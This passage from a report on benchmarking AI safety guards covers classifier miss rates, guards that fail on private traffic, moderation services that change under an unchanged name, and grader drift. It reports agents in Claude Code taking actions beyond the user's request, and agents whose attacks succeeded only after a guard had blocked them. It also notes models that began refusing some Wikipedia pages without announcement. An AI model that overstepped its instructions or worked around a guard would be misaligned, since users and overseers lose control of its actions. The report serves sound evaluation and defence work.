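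Mozilla.ai also asked two general-purpose judge models to spot faulty tool calls, such as those with a missing parameter or to a tool that doesn't exist. On 13,054 examples, neither model had an F1 above 40% with the basic instructions. Adding three worked examples raised FlowJudge's F1 to 50%, but its verdicts agreed only weakly from one run to the next. The company acknowledges that neither model was designed for this task, and their flexibility wasn't enough to make them reliable at it.

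### Traffic that nobody may read

Operators could address the mismatch by labeling a sample of the product's own traffic, but privacy often prevents this. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes services whose contracts or privacy settings forbid staff, and sometimes other models, to read what customers send. The operator of such a service can count the guard's flags but can't check whether they were right, and has even less chance of finding what the guard missed. Sending in test prompts with known answers measures performance only on those prompts.

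The three researchers tried using a second model to estimate the probability that each of the guard's verdicts was right. They had no labelled production traffic either, so they used 13 public datasets as stand-ins. They built the second model from 12 of them, treated the remaining one as unfamiliar traffic, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard that scored 85.3% in Young's study, averaged 68% accuracy across the 13 datasets.

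The best version used GPT-5.4 with a few labelled examples. A small Granite Guardian model was right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged 84% of its verdicts. The gains for the two stronger guards were at most 11 and 14 points. Granite Guardian showed no gain on OpenOrca, possibly because it made too few mistakes there to leave room for improvement. OpenOrca is the only one of the 13 datasets made up entirely of ordinary harmless requests, so it is probably the closest to everyday traffic.

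Other versions produced probabilities, but these were too unreliable for an operator to treat their average as the guard's accuracy. Even the best version was off by about 20 percentage points on average. The probabilities were more useful for ranking verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues could keep the 38% to 52% of verdicts rated most likely to be right with an error rate of 15%, and an operator could send the rest to a stronger guard. The researchers recommend the method for this purpose and not for measuring overall accuracy.

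Stricter privacy made the results worse. When the second model received only a scrambled numerical representation of each text, it outperformed relying on the guard alone by at most 3 points, and for Qwen3Guard it did slightly worse.

### False-alarm rates from live use

Few developers publish error rates from real use. Anthropic has done so for the classifier in Claude Code, its programming agent. In a setting called auto mode, the classifier decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews only those flags. These are the error rates in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

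| Inputs | Number | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% false positive rate is more useful to a developer than one measured on invented prompts, because it comes from people doing their jobs. But those people work at an AI company, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were safe.

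The classifier missed real dangerous actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic ones. The two sets differ in more than realism, since the real actions were cases of an agent overstepping its instructions and the synthetic ones were attempted leaks. The 17% miss rate on real actions is also imprecise. It is based on 52 examples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Those examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

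By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Anthropic also studied live sessions from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions where users approved each action by hand. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but customers chose their own setting, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work. The study also can't give a rate for all sessions, because it left out those that hadn't been flagged.

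One customer, Gusto, saw the classifier block something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't establish either claim. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe calls and a session contains 26 independent checks, about 10% of sessions will include a false alarm even if the agent never tries anything dangerous. Estimating how many of the blocks were justified would require reviewing a sample of them.

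Traffic recorded before a guard is installed also leaves out what an agent might try after being blocked. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran the same 389 agent tasks with and without a guard. With one guard, 34 attacks succeeded only when the guard was absent and five only when it was present. With a more lenient guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard present to the agent's reaction to being blocked. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second set of runs without a guard would reveal.

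## Whether others can reproduce the result

A second set of runs would show how much of Ray's result was due to chance, but not every guard benchmark can be rerun. Someone who has downloaded a guard can run it again years later, while a hosted guard may change next month. A test of a guarded system often also depends on a target model and a grader that their providers can change or withdraw.

"Reproducing a result" can mean reproducing its values, findings or conclusions, a distinction that *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) takes from Cohen and colleagues. A second team testing guards reproduces a value if it gets the same number, such as a recall of 75%. It reproduces a finding if its numbers differ but guard A still ranks ahead of guard B. It reproduces a conclusion if it tests other guards on other prompts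 and still concludes, for example, that input guards prevent little harm when the target model is cautious.

A result can be reproduced in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a stricter grader may raise every attack success rate without changing how the guards rank.

### What has to stay the same

| What the benchmark runs | What the evaluator can fix | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
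| A downloaded guard | Weights, template, policy, threshold, temperature, dataset revision | Borderline verdicts, if the hardware or serving software differs |
| A hosted guard | The inputs, and a dated version if the provider offers one | The model behind the name, its thresholds and any extra filters |
| A guarded system | All of the above, plus the system prompt, the tools and the rule after a flag | A hosted target model, its provider's filters, live web pages and a hosted grader |

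Artificial Analysis could fix nearly everything for the 14 models it ran itself. For OpenAI's moderation service, it controlled only the text it sent.

### How Perspective's scores changed

The best-documented case of a hosted classifier changing while keeping the same name is Perspective, the free toxicity service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Before September 2020, RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective's scores to select about 100,000 pieces of web text so that half scored above 0.5, the cut-off for "toxic". When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023, only a quarter scored above 0.5.

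The creators had split each text into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the service had become more lenient rather than just noisier.

HELM, a public leaderboard of language models, used Perspective to grade what the models wrote. It added models over several months and kept each one's original score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them. The researchers counted 24 changes of rank, but this overstates the difference because one model's rise pushes down every model it overtakes. OpenAI's text-curie-001, for example, rose from 35th to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Some of the scores and much of the ranking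 did not reproduce, but the conclusion about which models were least toxic did, because those models, many of them from the researchers' own company, Cohere, hardly changed rank.

The danger is greater when researchers copy an old score into a new table. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% for its worst outputs. A few months later, a newer version of Perspective scored the same outputs at 23.6%. Comparing a rival method's score from the newer version with UDDIA's published score would have made the rival look almost 10 points too good. The same problem arises when a table compares a hosted guard's old score with a new guard's recent one.

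Perspective's scores also supply the ground-truth labels for most of the Domyn benchmark. If Harsh and colleagues used the published scores, as seems likely, anyone can reproduce their numbers, because those scores are fixed in the dataset. But the 2023 version of Perspective would have labelled far fewer of the texts unsafe, which could change the guards' ranking by F1, as raising the cut-off did.

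Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive preserves those scores but has none for a new model's output, so a leaderboard that relies on Perspective can't fairly add another model after the shutdown.

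### OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists a dated version of the company's moderation model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which developers can request to keep the model's behaviour consistent. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise OpenAI for offering the model under a single name, omni-moderation-latest, which may refer to different versions over time. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still described the dated version as the company's Moderation API model. Artificial Analysis published its comparison that month, so it almost certainly tested this version, although it gives only the name "omni-moderation".

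Future tests that use the "latest" name will be harder to reproduce. OpenAI says in its guide to the service that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that developers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them. An evaluator should request the dated version and publish its name.

Providers eventually shut down even fixed versions of a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down its previous generation of moderation models, including the numbered version text-moderation-007, on October 27, 2025, six months after announcing it. Lin and colleagues' 2023 test of OpenAI's service on ToxicChat predates the current model, so nobody can reproduce that result now. As of its latest entry, from July 2026, the list gives no retirement date for the current model.

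A model sometimes stays the same under an unchanged name. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent text-moderation-latest the same inputs as an earlier study and got matching outputs, which let them date that model's results to July 2024. They also regularly asked language models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, and these models were less stable. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change, and the researchers could only guess at the causes.

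Users of other services may have no version to record. *Lost in Moderation (2025)* covers five commercial moderation services and lists an underlying model for only one.

Even a dated model name may not guarantee that a model's behavior stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. One model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, received the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and its preference for founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth. Facchini interprets this as version drift, a change in how a provider serves a model under the same name, which can include new default settings or safety filters. The cause remains uncertain because the 2025 logs don't record which model answered.

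Providers can also change which model a name refers to. Facchini reports that Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on October 8, 2026. Google documented the switch, but a benchmark that stored only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model.

Downloading a guard avoids these problems, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend clearly versioned open-weight models for new projects. For guards that take a custom policy, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, they warn that people version their prompts no more carefully than companies versioned their models.

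### Filters that belong to the provider

When an evaluator rents access to a target model, the provider's filter can screen the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the evaluator. The evaluator can then mistake the filter's refusals for the target model's.

A provider's own filter distorts the no-guard baseline. Suppose a target model would answer 40 of 100 harmful prompts, but the provider's filter stops 30 of those answers. The evaluator records the remaining 10 as the result without a guard, then adds a guard that catches 9 of them and concludes that it lowers the attack success rate by 9 points. On an unfiltered copy of the model, the same guard might catch 36 of the 40 and lower the rate by 36 points. If the provider later loosens its filter, anyone who repeats the test will measure a much larger reduction, although neither the guard nor the target model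 has changed.

Testers can sometimes tell from the response that a filter was involved. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes refused in ordinary sentences and sometimes returned an error stating that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. OpenAI's documentation didn't list that error. DeepSeek's service returned "Content Exists Risk" and classified the request as invalid, although its format was correct.

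Software that discards invalid requests would therefore discard the prompts that the filter blocked. In the example above, dropping the 30 blocked prompts would leave 10 harmful answers out of 70, raising the baseline from 10% to 14%.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by saving every error code and empty response separately from written refusals, or avoid it by running an open-weight target model themselves. According to OpenAI, a developer can also request moderation scores in the same call as an answer, and the model still writes the answer normally. The evaluator can then apply the blocking rule separately.

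### How much the sample matters

Even if nothing changes, a second team that draws new prompts of the same kind will get a slightly different score. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

It is widest when the rate is near 50%:

| Inputs | Margin at 50% | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | One cell in Zhang and colleagues' grid |
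| 450 | ±4.6 points | XSTest |
| 7,232 | ±1.2 points | All the prompts in the Artificial Analysis comparison |

The last margin applies to accuracy over all the prompts. Recall depends only on the unsafe ones. XSTest has 200 of those, so a recall near 50% has a margin of about 7 points. ToxicChat has roughly 360, so the margin there is about 5 points. The headline score is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores from three datasets, so it is less precise than the total of 7,232 suggests.

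These margins cover the choice of prompts, not how far a score will move when someone reruns the same ones. A downloaded guard at temperature 0 should give almost the same score on a rerun, whether the test has 100 prompts or 10,000. In a system test, the target model adds variation. Zhang and colleagues collected one grid of 32 cells twice, and the typical cell moved by 3 points. When WildGuard read the prompt as the attacker sent it, its blocks stayed between 28 and 30 per 100, while the target models' refusals went from 34–44 to 33–45. The order of the three types of defence stayed the same. They also measured drift of up to 10 points between collection periods, so a small difference between guards tested months apart means little.

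### Comparing verdicts prompt by prompt

Guards that label the same prompts can have overlapping margins and still differ reliably, because only the prompts they disagree on affect the comparison. The 95% margin on the gap between their scores is

1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n,

where a is the number of prompts that only guard A got right and b is the number that only guard B got right. In the earlier example of two guards and 1,000 unsafe prompts, a was 30 and b was 10, so the margin on the 2-point gap is about 1.2 points, compared with about 3.6 points for separate samples.

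The method also works for comparing one hosted guard with itself a few months later, but only if someone keeps the individual verdicts. *The Moving Target (2026)*, an audit of how benchmark scores drift between releases of open chat models, didn't keep them for its published numbers, so readers have the totals but can't check which answers changed.

### When the grader changes

A system test's score can also change because the grader has changed, even if the guard and the target model haven't. The clearest recent measurements of this come from graders of essays and research papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts (2026)* compares two versions of Claude Opus that rated the same 24 papers. Both had instructions to accept roughly the top 30%, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way. The sample was large enough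 to show a difference between the versions, because the chance of such a one-sided result would be about 1 in 260,000 if changes in either direction were equally likely.

An evaluator can't correct for a change in the grader's version with a fixed adjustment. In *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, a study of essay scoring, all five version changes made the grader harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one family of models.

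Some of the disagreement between versions is noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)* reports that 18.2% of top picks changed when one version of GPT-5.5 scored the same material twice, and 27.3% changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of the upgrade would therefore have shown up without it, and an evaluator who ran each version only once couldn't have known this.

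Safety graders may be more consistent than reviewers deciding whether to accept a paper, because they usually answer a narrower question. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same responses again, the number of refusals was within 1 point of the first result. But a grader can repeat its own mistakes, and this check doesn't show whether a different grader would agree.

OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini on December 11, 2026. Google already shut down gemini-2.0-flash, one of the hosted target models in the same study, on June 1, according to Facchini. The main result is easier to reproduce than those dates suggest, because WildGuard and its two target models can be downloaded and the software counts WildGuard's blocks by exact match. A later team can repeat those counts without a grader and needs to replace GPT-5-mini only to grade the target models'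 refusals.

If the original responses survive, a team that repeats the test with a new grader should have it grade both the old and new responses. Any difference between the old and new grades on the old responses comes from the grader, while any difference between the new grader's results for the two sets comes from the system or from chance.

### Results with a date on them

Defenders of system tests can accept all of this and still argue that a test nobody can rerun is worth doing. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". If a guarded assistant gave harmful answers to 5% of a set of attacks on September 14, that remains true of that date even if the provider changed the system in October. A company deciding that week whether to launch the assistant would learn more from this figure than from a repeatable test of a guard and target model from 2023.

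The argument is sound for a claim about one product at one time, but not for comparisons over time. If one guard was tested with a hosted target model in March and another in October, the difference in their results may come from changes to the target model between those months. The guards have to be run in the same period, preferably on alternating prompts.

A dated result also needs better records than a repeatable one, because readers can't check it by running it again. The 2026 runs recorded the name of the model that returned each answer, but to identify the 2025 models, Facchini had to rely on the original code and, for three of the four, on old billing records. In addition to the reporting record described earlier, evaluators should save the raw responses, the time of each call and every version name the provider returns.

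It is hard to say how long such a result stays useful. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. Of the four models tested in 2025, only one was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but possibly only two weeks for a preview. It can also retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. These notice periods apply to retirement, and a provider can adjust a safety filter without retiring the model.

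Facchini therefore proposes repeating audits when the model changes instead of once a year. Evaluators need another trigger for unannounced changes. For leaderboards, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed control set and sending it to the classifier again each time a new model is added to the leaderboard. If the scores change, the evaluator needs to rescore every earlier result.

Comparing verdicts prompt by prompt makes such a check quite sensitive. Suppose a hosted guard classifies the same 450 prompts every week, and one week 12 verdicts change from "unsafe" to "safe" while none change the other way. The share flagged falls by only 2.7 points, well inside the 4.6-point margin of error for a single score near 50%. But if random changes were equally likely in both directions, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be about 1 in 2,000.

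Some conclusions hold even when the exact numbers can't be reproduced. In Facchini's study, the preference for founders from elite universities appeared in all 16 combinations of model and test date, although its size varied and most of the original models were no longer available. When six models judged six different business pitches, the preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from one model. Karne's finding that guards mostly catch what the target model already refuses may be just as reproducible, since it held for all seven monitors. But Karne tested them with only one target model, so the experiment would need to be repeated with others to find out.
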